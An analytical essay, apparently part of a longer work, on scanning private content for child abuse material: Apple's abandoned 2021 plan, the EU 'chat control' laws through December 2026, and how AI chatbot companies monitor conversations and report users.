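Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described the plan on Twitter the day before Apple announced it, so critics began objecting before Apple had explained it. Thousands of people signed an open letter asking Apple to stop, and two weeks later more than 90 civil society organisations signed another. Reuters reported that Apple employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel, many of them expressing fear that repressive governments would use it to look for other material.

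Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both worried about what else Apple's scanner might look for later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). *Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptographic design, notes that critics largely accepted Apple's security proofs and objected on other grounds. Apple had shown convincingly that it would learn nothing about innocent users, but this did not address the worry about later uses.

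Apple had made things harder for itself by announcing three features at once. The first was the photo check. The second would warn children about nude pictures in Apple's Messages app, and could alert the parents of those under 13. The third changed how Siri and Search answered queries about CSAM. Many people confused the first two and concluded that Apple would read their messages or report their baby photos. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, admitted that releasing the features together had frightened people, and insisted that "nothing is happening with your messages", as MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021) reported. Clearing up the confusion did not end the protest, because the better-informed critics had understood the features from the start.

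An early version of NeuralHash was already in the iPhone's operating system, and outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous people had made pairs of different pictures with the same hash and released a tool for making more. According to Abelson and colleagues, someone also found two pairs of unrelated photos whose hashes matched by accident in ImageNet, a large public collection of research images.

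These collisions hurt Apple's reputation more than its safeguards. To get an account reported, an attacker would still have needed 30 fake matches that also fooled a second hash, which Apple kept secret on its servers, and got past an employee. The realistic use of fake matches was to overwhelm Apple's reviewers. But most people who heard about the collisions learned only that someone had broken the fingerprint, about a week after Apple had said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account in a year was less than one in a trillion.

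On 3 September 2021 Apple postponed the features, saying it had listened to customers, advocacy groups and researchers and would take some months to collect views and make improvements. Nobody outside Apple knows which objection mattered most.

### The case against scanning on the device

*Bugs in our Pockets*, the fullest statement of the critics' case, came out six weeks after the delay. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design and postponing the launch. They also thought Apple had used some of the best people in the field and had still failed to design a safe system. If they were right, the problem was client-side scanning itself, and better engineering would not fix it.

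Abelson and colleagues argued that a server holds what a user has chosen to send to a company, while a phone also holds notes, drafts and photos that the user has never sent to anyone. Antivirus software runs on the device too, but it works for the owner, while a CSAM scanner works against the owner on behalf of someone else. Apple's scanner would only have checked photos bound for iCloud, but they replied that Apple had chosen this limit and that a small change to the software could extend the search to everything on the phone.

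Critics made the same complaint about each of Apple's other safeguards. The rule that two jurisdictions must supply a hash depended on Apple's willingness to enforce it, and Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Governments could also cooperate, and the critics asked what Apple should do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. A government could also press Apple to lower the threshold of 30 matches.

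Apple replied that its reviewers would look only for child abuse, so a government that secretly added a protest photo to the list would achieve nothing unless it also told the reviewers about the photo and forced them to report it. Apple promised to refuse any such demand. This is a good answer to secret tampering, because a conspiracy involving two child-safety organisations and Apple's reviewers would be hard to hide. Apple's safeguards would not protect against an open change in the law, which a company cannot disobey for long in a country where it wants to sell phones.

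In 2009 China ordered that all new PCs come with Green Dam, a program presented as a pornography filter. It also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported users to the authorities, and its bugs let any website a user visited take over the computer. China's government never intended a narrow scanner, so the case is weak evidence about a scanner from Apple, but it is better evidence that users cannot easily see what such a program searches for.

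Abelson and colleagues also doubted that the system would catch many offenders. They cited experiments by Jain and others in which nearly invisible changes to a picture hid it from perceptual hashing in 99.9% of cases. Loosening the match to catch the altered pictures would flag far too many innocent ones to review. Offenders could also avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

Their last argument was that the expense of wiretaps protects people, because it forces the police to choose their targets. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, but a scanner on every phone makes searching one more person almost free.

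### The reply from GCHQ

Levy and Robinson, the two GCHQ officials, responded in July 2022 with *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*. They complained that the debate treated online child abuse as one problem, the sharing of known pictures between offenders, when they had identified seven. These included grooming, live-streamed abuse, and teenagers willingly sending each other nude photos. They argued that how much a weakness in the scanner matters depends on which of the seven problems the scanner is meant to address.

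Levy and Robinson accepted that offenders who swap pictures with each other will install modified apps that report nothing, and that this is a real problem. This hardly matters for detecting grooming, because a child being groomed has no reason to switch off a detector. They also accepted that someone might send pictures crafted to cause a false match and get an innocent person investigated, but noted that several independent checks stand between a match and the police. To guard against function creep, they proposed the publicly verified list. They acknowledged that the legal and policy problems would probably be harder than the technical ones, but thought they could still be solved.

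Their reply on evasion is convincing for grooming, but it doesn't answer the objection to Apple's plan, which looked for collections of known images. They conceded that evasion is a real problem for detecting such collections. Their reply suggests a different kind of tool, and they proposed a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone, warns the child if a conversation looks like grooming, and encourages the child to report it. The company sees nothing unless the child decides to send it.

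Campaigners often quote the 29.4 million reports that NCMEC received in 2021, but Levy and Robinson thought the figure meant little without context. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 of those reports and passed 20,038 to local police forces. British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people for child abuse offences that year and protected more than 8,700 children. The two officials acknowledged that they could not show how many of those cases began with a company's report, so supporters of scanning had no measurement of how much would be lost without it.

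The two sides ultimately differed over how far to rely on the law. Abelson and colleagues concluded that once scanners were on every phone, the law would be the only protection left, and they thought this too dangerous. Levy and Robinson were willing to rely on it. By then EU lawmakers were already considering a proposed law that would have required something like client-side scanning on encrypted services.

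### Withdrawal

In 2021 some observers guessed that Apple wanted the photo check so that it could encrypt iCloud photos without protecting abusers. In December 2022 Apple introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos and confirmed that it had abandoned the check. For users who turn the encryption on, Apple can no longer check photos on its servers either.

Apple gave its reasons for dropping the plan in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was preparing a campaign to make it reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Critics had made the same arguments in 2021, when Apple thought it could prevent that surveillance by refusing governments'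 demands.

### The feature that survived

Apple kept its nudity warning for children, called Communication Safety. A classifier on the child's phone checks pictures in Messages. If a picture seems sexually explicit, the phone blurs it, warns the child and offers help, but the child can still choose to look. The phone does the same before the child sends such a picture. Apple does not learn that the warning appeared. In Apple's original design, parents had to switch the feature on, and nobody could enable it on an adult's account.

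This is also client-side scanning, and it uses a classifier, the less accurate of the two methods. It caused much less trouble than the photo check because a mistake does so little harm. A child who gets a wrong warning taps through it and sees a harmless picture.

The one serious objection concerned the alerts to parents. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that they could reveal a child's sexuality to a hostile family and lead to abuse. Abelson and colleagues had a similar worry about controlling partners. Apple dropped the alerts before it released the feature in December 2021, and the dispute died down. It has since added a similar optional warning for adults. Apple learned which part of the design people objected to and could remove it without defeating the feature's purpose. It could not do the same with the photo check, because the whole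 purpose of that check was to report people.

### Lawsuits over not scanning

Apple's withdrawal satisfied the privacy critics and angered some victims of abuse. In December 2024 two women using the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica sued the company in federal court in California. Other people had stored and shared images of their childhood abuse on iCloud for years, and the women argued that the product was defective because it lacked readily available detection tools. They sought to represent about 2,680 victims and claimed $32.8 billion, or some $12 million each, according to 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their case cited NeuralHash, the detector Apple had announced and then dropped. Apple told the court that it dropped the detector to avoid risks to users' security and privacy.

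Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. She relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs had argued that the missing scanner was a design flaw, a kind of claim that Section 230 sometimes doesn't block. Wise reasoned that a tool for detecting abuse images has to examine what users upload, so choosing whether to use one is a decision about other people's content, which Section 230 protects. She held that this protection applied even if Apple knew in general that people used iCloud for such images. She also held that Apple had not broken its duty to report CSAM to NCMEC, because it had never identified any of the images in question.

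Wise was unhappy with the result. She wrote that lawmakers who want companies to look for this material must require it by law, while admitting that millions of people would lose some privacy. She called the victims "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape." The law professor Eric Goldman complained on his blog, in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, that she mentioned encryption only twice and treated it as an afterthought, although it was the main reason for Apple's decision. He also thought Apple had brought some of the pressure on itself by showing governments and victims that it was willing to scan. After the ruling, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they were weighing their options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

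A second case is harder for Apple to end because the plaintiff is a state. West Virginia's attorney general sued in February 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging that Apple's business practices shield CSAM. The state calls this the first such suit by a government body over Apple's cloud storage. Douglas (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that the case went back from federal to state court in July. Apple can still use its best defence, Section 230, which also applies in state courts.

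## The EU dispute over scanning private messages, 2020 to 2026

Apple could drop its photo check on its own, but no single company can end the European Union's dispute over scanning private messages, because it is about what the law should allow. American law left Google free to check Luke Wilson's email because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. EU law also protects the confidentiality of messages against companies, so a provider that wants to scan them needs lawmakers to make an exception. Both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, must approve the exception, and opponents can try to block its renewal each time it expires.

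### Two laws with one nickname

Critics call two laws "chat control". One is a temporary exception that lets companies scan private messages if they want to. The other is a proposed permanent law, still under negotiation. The original version would have let authorities order companies to scan.

The exception exists because lawmakers changed a definition. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, but for years it did not cover webmail or messaging apps. A broader definition extended it to these services on 21 December 2020, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The change meant that existing scanning broke the rules.

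Facebook stopped checking private messages in the EU, and NCMEC's reports about EU users fell by more than half in the following months. Google and Microsoft continued their checks. In July 2021 the EU passed a regulation that suspended the confidentiality rules for providers that looked for CSAM or grooming and met certain conditions. EU officials call such scanning voluntary because no company has to do it. Microsoft can use the exception for Outlook, Google for Gmail and Meta for Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026). Lawmakers meant the regulation to last three years, until a permanent law was ready. In April 2024 they extended it to 3 April 2026.

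The European Commission published its proposal for a permanent law on 11 May 2022. It would oblige hosting and messaging services to prevent, detect, report and remove CSAM, and to do much the same for grooming, according to a summary in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It would create an EU Centre to support this work. Campaigners call the exception "Chat Control 1.0" and the proposal "Chat Control 2.0". The proposal drew most of the public anger, although the dramatic votes of 2026 were about the exception.

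### How a detection order would have worked

The Commission's 2022 text set out a procedure with several stages:

1. A service would assess the risk that people were using it for child abuse, and take steps to reduce that risk.
2. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order.
3. The court would weigh the risk against the harm to users' rights. It could set a limit of up to 24 months for an order about images, and 12 months for one about grooming.
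4. The service would install detection software, either its own or software that the EU Centre supplied free, and check content against the Centre's indicators (hashes and similar data).
5. It would report what it found to the Centre, which would discard obvious mistakes and pass the rest to the police.

Supporters pointed out that a judge could be involved and that a detection order could be issued only after milder measures had failed. But judges approve wiretaps for particular suspects, whereas a detection order applied to a service or part of one. If some unknown users of a messaging app were probably sharing abuse images, a court could order the app to check everyone's messages.

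Orders could cover known images, new images and grooming, so services would have needed classifiers as well as hash matching. Grooming orders applied only to conversations involving a child, so a service would first have had to find out which of its users were children, which meant checking the ages of adults too.

The proposal did not ban end-to-end encryption, but it made no exception for encrypted services. The Commission let providers choose any technology that could carry out the order. A company that cannot read its users' messages could comply only by removing the encryption or by checking messages on the user's phone before they are encrypted, as Apple had planned to do with photos. The proposal could therefore force a service to adopt client-side scanning, although it did not use that term.

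### The objections

In a joint opinion in July 2022, the EU's data protection authorities said the proposal's conditions for an order were so vague that scanning could become general in practice. They wanted lawmakers to remove grooming detection because software would have to analyse the text of conversations among people who were not suspected of anything.

The most awkward objection came from the Council's own lawyers, who advise the governments that would have to pass the law. Their advice, written in April 2023 and leaked soon afterwards, relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lets lawmakers limit the right to privacy only if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The lawyers argued that a law giving access to the content of everyone's messages, with no link between the people searched and any crime, risks destroying that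 essence. If it does, no benefit can justify the law, because the essence of a right cannot be weighed against benefits.

In June 2026 they objected again because a new compromise still involved a general search of people's communications, though they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Meister (2026) reported this in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, based on leaked minutes. He works for the German site netzpolitik.org, which both reports on the proposal and campaigns against it. Much of what the public knows about the closed negotiations comes from documents the site published.

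Scientists warned of false positives and argued against scanners on phones in open letters, including a 2023 joint statement and a letter that 304 researchers signed in September 2024. Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, a non-profit messaging service that encrypts everything, said it would leave the EU market before it would build scanning into its app. The threat was credible because Signal's appeal rests on nobody else being able to read the messages.

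### The case for scanning

The Commission, the police and child-protection groups begin their case with the number of children affected. The ECLAG coalition's *Briefing note on the proposed Regulation combating child sexual abuse* (2025) says that one in five children in Europe suffers sexual violence or abuse, and counts more than 63 million images and videos worldwide in 2024. Reports fell steeply, from the 35.9 million NCMEC received in 2023 to more than 20 million in 2024, although the note says they had reached "unprecedented levels".

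The fall gives supporters of the law a better argument than the supposed record does. In 2022, chat, messaging and email services produced about 1.02 million of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU, or 68%. By 2024 they produced 344,000, or 36%. Reports from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly over the same period. These figures come from the European Commission's second evaluation of the exception, *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). NCMEC attributes part of the drop to messaging services adopting end-to-end encryption and ending their checks. If that is right, voluntary scanning will find less each year however much scanning the law allows, because companies can choose to stop seeing what their users send. An order that reached encrypted services would have prevented this.

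Supporters also argue that suspicion often begins with a scan. Police can already get a warrant against someone they suspect, but a man who sends abuse images from a private account may never come to their attention if no child has reported him and no software flags a picture. A law that allowed scanning only of suspects would therefore mostly miss people like him. This argument supports scanning everybody's messages, whether scanning is voluntary or mandatory for companies, and it has lasted longer in the negotiations than the argument for requiring companies to scan.

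### Three years without a majority in the Council

Parliament settled its position on the permanent law in November 2023. It kept detection orders but excluded encrypted messages and allowed orders only against particular users or groups whom a judge had reason to suspect. Negotiations could not start until the Council agreed on its own position, which took another two years.

Most of the Council votes that are often described as failed never took place, because the country holding the rotating presidency counted its support and cancelled them. In June 2024 Belgium proposed "upload moderation", under which users of encrypted apps would agree to have their pictures and links checked or lose the ability to send them. It withdrew the text on the day ambassadors were due to vote. Hungary then proposed scanning only for known abuse images, but found no majority that December. Poland suggested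 making scanning voluntary, but governments that wanted it to be mandatory refused.

Denmark went back to compulsory scanning, and on 3 October 2025 it circulated a text for ministers to approve that month. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population, more than half the share opponents need to block a law. Thousands of people had been writing to politicians, many through a website that produced ready-made emails. A few days after Denmark circulated its text, the German government ruled out scanning without suspicion, and Denmark cancelled the vote.

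This was the clearest success of the public campaign. Germany held so large a share of the votes that campaigners only had to persuade its undecided government.

The Council finally agreed on a position on 26 November 2025, according to a draft recital in Patrick Breyer's *Regulation EU 2021 1232 Consolidated Proposed Changes* (2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, is the best-known campaigner against both laws. The Council dropped compulsory scanning, which had caused the protests, but proposed to make permanent the voluntary scanning that most users had never heard of.

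### What the evaluation found

The Commission published its evaluation of voluntary scanning the next day. Five companies had reported to the Commission for 2023 and 2024: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. They found very different amounts.

| Company | CSAM or grooming found in the EU, 2024 | What its error rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.5 million items | Items restored after an appeal (0.12%) |
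| Microsoft | More than 5,800 items | No rate, for lack of data |
| Yubo | 4,484 cases, mostly grooming | Flags on which moderators took no action (13%) |
| Google | 1,824 items | Hash matches that reviewers rejected (0.54%) |
| LinkedIn | 1 image | Successful appeals (0%) |

Meta found more than 99% of the total, so the European dispute over voluntary scanning is largely about one company. Meta's figure had been 3.6 million a year earlier. The company began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which fits NCMEC's explanation for the fall in reports.

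LinkedIn checked about 49 million images and videos from the EU over the two years and found three illegal pictures, or one in 16 million. That rate is about 40 times lower than on Microsoft's services worldwide. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged one innocent item in ten million would produce more false flags than true ones. LinkedIn can scan its users only because hash matching makes so few mistakes, and a classifier there would mostly flag innocent people.

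The error rates in the last column do not measure the same thing. Meta counted only items it restored after users appealed, so it left out anyone wrongly flagged who did not appeal or whose appeal failed. Meta's appeals fell from about 254,500 in 2023 to 76,900 in 2024, and the share that succeeded fell from 4.6% to 2.3%. Meta may have made fewer mistakes or become stricter about appeals. The Commission said it could draw no conclusions from such figures because the companies had not explained why they restored items.

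The Commission's evaluation confused two measures of a classifier's accuracy. It cited the child-safety organisation Thorn for a CSAM classifier that can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of legal pictures that are wrongly flagged. One can't be worked out from the other without knowing what share of the scanned pictures is illegal. If a scanner has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 90% of illegal pictures, 99% of its flags will be correct only if about one picture in ten is illegal. That might be true of a test set, but on some real services the share is nearer one in a million. Campaigners and charities had already confused the two rates, and the evaluation repeated the error at the point where lawmakers needed to judge whether scanning for new images works.

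The national figures were worse. EU law required governments to count the reports they received, the children they identified and the offenders they convicted. Poland recorded 145 reports in 2022, while NCMEC counted more than 235,000 concerning Poland that year. Portugal sent no data. Germany gave the number of child victims in all its investigations, including those with no connection to the internet.

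Austria's figures are unusually clear because it counted only children whom police had identified from NCMEC reports. Police identified 25 children in three years from about 44,000 reports, or about one for every 1,800. These figures don't support the impression that each report represents a child in danger, but reports that identify no new child can still be useful. Many known pictures show children whom police elsewhere identified long ago, and arresting someone who shares them may protect a child who appears in no picture. In Sweden, police ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with reports they had set aside, some since 2018. More scanning would not have helped there without more police officers.

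The law allowed scanning only if it was proportionate, so the Commission had to say whether it was. It found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", and then concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It also argued against setting a required number of rescued children, given the damage that abuse does to each one, and said that thousands of children had been identified during the period.

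In *Chat control evaluation report*, the campaigner Breyer accused the Commission of failing to link scanning to convictions. He also argued that lawmakers must not make an exception to a basic right permanent on such evidence. He is right that data this patchy would not show the scanning to be disproportionate even if it were. But the Commission's evaluation doesn't show that scanning fails, either. Governments did not collect the numbers that would have settled the question, and the companies did not tell the Commission whether they had carried out the privacy assessments that the law required.

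### The exception lapses

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the exception by another two years, to April 2028. On 11 March 2026 Parliament agreed to an extension that would end in August 2027 and would not cover encrypted messages. Companies could look only for known CSAM or for material that a user or a recognised organisation had flagged, and only among users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*.

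These conditions would have ended most of the scanning that the exception allowed. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat in charge of the file, said the Commission's evaluations had not clearly shown that scanning for unknown material and grooming worked, according to a statement reposted in TUIDA News' *Child sexual abuse online*. Parliament treated the missing evidence as a reason to narrow the law, although the Commission had not treated it as a reason to stop.

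The Council wanted the Commission's version without changes. Talks collapsed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The 458 members who voted for an extension on 11 March had supported a much narrower law, and many of them preferred no law to the broader one.

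EU lawmakers' rejection of the extension drew strong criticism. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he was deeply disappointed, according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026). His government had helped to block compulsory scanning only five months earlier, but it had never opposed voluntary scanning as firmly. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern in a statement, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The Italian children's helpline Telefono Azzurro (2026) predicted that platforms would stop all their detection.

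The exception expired after 3 April, but not all platforms stopped scanning. Google reaffirmed its commitment to child safety, and Meister reported in June that big companies were still scanning, which he called illegal. According to the recitals of the later regulation, providers cannot rely on general data protection rules alone, which supports his reading of the law. The companies seem to have judged that regulators would not punish them for trying to find abused children. They were probably right about the politics, but it is odd for a practice to continue after a democracy has voted it down.

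No figures have been published yet for reports during the lapse, so nobody can say whether Europol's fear came true. The fall in reports after December 2020 is a poor guide to what happened in 2026, because Facebook switched its scanner off that time. If the big companies mostly kept scanning during the lapse, the number of reports may hardly have changed, and the lapse would tell us little about how useful scanning is. Companies must submit their first reports under the new regulation early in 2027, but these only have to cover scanning that falls within it, so companies may never have to account for what they did during the lapse.

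### The exception returns

After the rejection, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, suggested that governments ignore the vote and push the text through again, according to EDRi's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga*, an account by campaigners. On 2 July the Council adopted the text as its formal position and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. Proposals seldom reach that stage this way.

The second reading put the burden on the text's opponents. At first reading, a simple majority of those voting can reject a proposal, but at second reading the Council's text becomes law unless an absolute majority of all members rejects or amends it. Members who abstain or are absent therefore help the text pass. Parliament has 720 seats, so an absolute majority is normally 361, the figure that campaigners and most journalists used. Parliament put it at 360, presumably because one or two seats were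 vacant.

| Date in 2026 | Question before Parliament | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Extend, but only for suspects and for known or flagged material | 458 | 103 | 63 | Adopted as negotiating position |
| 26 March | Extend as the Commission proposed | 228 | 311 | 92 | Rejected, so the exception lapsed |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, 46 votes short |
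| 9 July | Reject the text after amendment | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed |

On 9 July more members voted to reject the Council's text than to keep it, but there were too few votes to reject it, so the text survived, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). More than 100 members did not vote. An attempt to limit scanning to suspects identified by a court also failed. Members backed it by 322 to 255, according to Breyer's *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026), but this was too few votes for it to pass.

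One change did get an absolute majority: excluding all communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Between the two votes on rejecting the law, support for rejection fell by 38, though only 15 fewer members took part. Some opponents probably found the law tolerable once it excluded encrypted messages. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reported that the exclusion satisfied neither side.

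Breyer called the exclusion symbolic because providers do not scan encrypted messages anyway. He is right for now, but the words "or will be" also keep the exception from covering client-side scanning. If a phone checks a picture before encrypting it, the picture is still one to which encryption will be applied. Without those words, a company could have argued that the picture was unencrypted when it was checked.

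The Council of the EU accepted Parliament's changes in a written vote completed on 23 July, according to its *Outcome of the written procedure completed on 23 July 2026* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

### What the 2026 regulation allows

Companies may scan messages for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, but not audio. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to abuse and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. For grooming, it has to rely on indicators such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. The rule is difficult to apply because a classifier that can tell grooming from a friendly chat has to be sensitive to meaning in some way, and the regulation does not define the line between detecting a pattern and understanding the substance.

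A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies may report a match with a known image without this confirmation, much as Google did in the Wilson case. They must tell users clearly that they use the exception, offer a way to complain, and delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months. Anyone whose account they block can also complain to a regulator or go to court.

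They also have to assess each tool's effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority before using it. A company that had been using a tool without finishing this consultation got an extra eight months if it began the process within one month. Since the 2021 exception already required the consultation for most tools, lawmakers evidently suspected that some companies had skipped it.

The regulation's text repeatedly describes its rules as temporary and strictly limited, which is part of their legal defence. The recitals acknowledge that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users, and identify permanent, general monitoring of everyone's communications in particular as an interference with confidentiality. But by April 2028 the rules will have applied for more than six years, with one gap of less than four months. Each extension makes it harder to call them temporary,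 and the Council now wants to make them permanent.

### The talks in December 2026

The negotiations over the permanent law began in December 2025 and went quite well, except that the three institutions could not agree on scanning private messages. By late May they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law, which Meister called a great success if it lasted. At the end of September they agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre, which may search publicly accessible content for both known and new CSAM.

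The Commission's 2022 proposal would make scanning compulsory and apply it to everyone. Parliament wants to keep scanning compulsory but limit it to suspects, while the Council wants to allow scanning of everyone but make it voluntary. Parliament, the institution most worried about surveillance, is therefore defending detection orders, and governments that once demanded them are trying to delete them.

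Parliament's negotiators want a judge to approve each search and companies to look only for known material. The Council fears that companies would then make fewer discoveries than they do now through voluntary scanning. It also doubts that orders against suspects would add much, because police can already demand a suspect's data from the provider and examine it themselves. I think this second point is stronger than it first appears. If Parliament wins completely, the new law will give police little that they lack today, and its main effect will be to end voluntary scanning, which Parliament's supporters would say is its purpose.

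Ireland, which took over the presidency in July, sought a compromise. One of its proposals would let a company scan private messages, voluntarily or under an order, only under a "search plan" describing its technology and its safeguards against mistakes. Searches would target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, found that even Germany's negotiators did not know what a search plan was. If "specific parts" could include all private messages on Instagram, the restriction would have little effect.

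By late November the talks were stuck. Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who is Parliament's lead negotiator, had reached compromises with the presidency, but the negotiators from the other political groups refused to support them. According to a classified letter from Germany's mission in Brussels, the presidency was considering approaching the group leaders instead (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The presidency denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate who negotiates for the Greens, said Parliament could not give way because courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

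The presidency then offered a new text, which leaked on 1 December. It would keep voluntary scanning permanently, add broader detection orders, and remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that removing this protection could let companies check messages on phones before encrypting them (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). It is unclear whether Ireland intends this. A company would still have to want to scan its encrypted service. Signal certainly does not, but Apple did in 2021, so this could happen. Deleting the words that Parliament had won in July was also bound to look deliberate.

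Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called the offer ridiculous, arguing that combining mass surveillance with targeted measures is no compromise between the two. A campaign coalition wrote to Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, reminding her that the government had ruled out scanning without suspicion in 2025 and accusing the interior ministry of supporting it in Brussels. Leaked minutes from June partly support the accusation, as they record Germany as favouring wide voluntary scanning. Although the Council has a common mandate, its members were divided. France and Hungary wanted the widest possible scope, while Italy, Poland and Austria were critical.

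The bar association's president, Stefan von Raumer, rejected the idea that scanning becomes acceptable because companies choose to do it, which is the main point of disagreement with the Council. The Council considers a voluntary check by a company milder than an order from the state. The lawyers argue that the person whose messages are scanned is in the same position either way, and that an order at least requires a judge to justify it.

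EU ambassadors met on 2 December, and the presidency hopes to finish the negotiations on 8 December, three weeks before its term ends. As of 6 December there is no deal on private messages. Even if the talks fail, the temporary exception will protect companies that scan unencrypted messages until it expires in April 2028, so the governments have little need to hurry. For Parliament's negotiators, a delay would mean that companies kept scanning the messages of people whom nobody suspects, although most members voting in July had backed limiting scanning to suspects.

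## AI companies' misuse checks and reports to the police, 2025 and 2026

The EU's rules protect messages that people send to each other, but someone who types to a chatbot is writing to a company's own software, which has to process the text to answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, can therefore check conversations on their own computers, and both do. They look for CSAM, as email providers do, but also for malicious code, propaganda campaigns and people planning violence. In a small number of cases they tell the police what someone typed.

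In 2025, people complained mostly that AI companies might report their users to the police. In February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had banned without telling the police carried out a mass shooting in Canada. People then complained that OpenAI had not reported the user, and these complaints harmed the company much more than the earlier ones.

### How the checks work

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a ChatGPT conversation can go through five stages:

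1. Software examines what users write and how they behave. OpenAI uses classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering.
2. If the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, decides that the user broke the rules, or passes the case on for a closer look.
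4. If the breach deserves a ban, OpenAI closes the account and may close any others the same person has. It also tries to stop that person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, investigators rate the risk against a set of criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. If the risk to other people looks imminent and credible, OpenAI tells the police.

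In the second stage, OpenAI's reviewers have the context that Google's reviewers lacked when they judged the two fathers' medical photos. A reviewer can see that a threat belongs to a detective story the user has been writing all week, but only by reading some of the story.

OpenAI also wants its software to take earlier messages into account, because some risks show up only over a long conversation or across several. In May 2026 it announced updates that help ChatGPT detect such gradual changes, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Checking for growing danger requires some record of what a person has been saying, whereas a scanner for known abuse images can check each photo without keeping a record of it.

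Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each check for one type of harm, and several can run on the same conversation at once. They work while the user is still chatting, so if one flags a likely request for help with spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a few cases, it stops Claude from answering. Anthropic can also warn users or close their accounts, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

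Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. A propaganda campaign, for example, may consist of thousands of harmless-looking requests for short posts. To monitor for harmful hacking and for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic uses software to summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together. Analysing them together can reveal misuse by an account that no single request would show.

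Anthropic tells consumers that its employees cannot open their conversations by default. The exceptions are that users can agree to share a chat when they send feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team can read chats when they need to enforce the company's rules. The second exception covers everything the classifiers flag, so the default mainly protects people against employees who might read chats out of curiosity. Business customers have different terms.

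On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if it shows that someone is fixating on violence, which is a milder response than a ban. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. These limits will annoy some historians and crime writers. But ending a chat needlessly does far less harm than a needless police visit, so OpenAI can let software decide alone when to end a chat.

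### Objections in 2025

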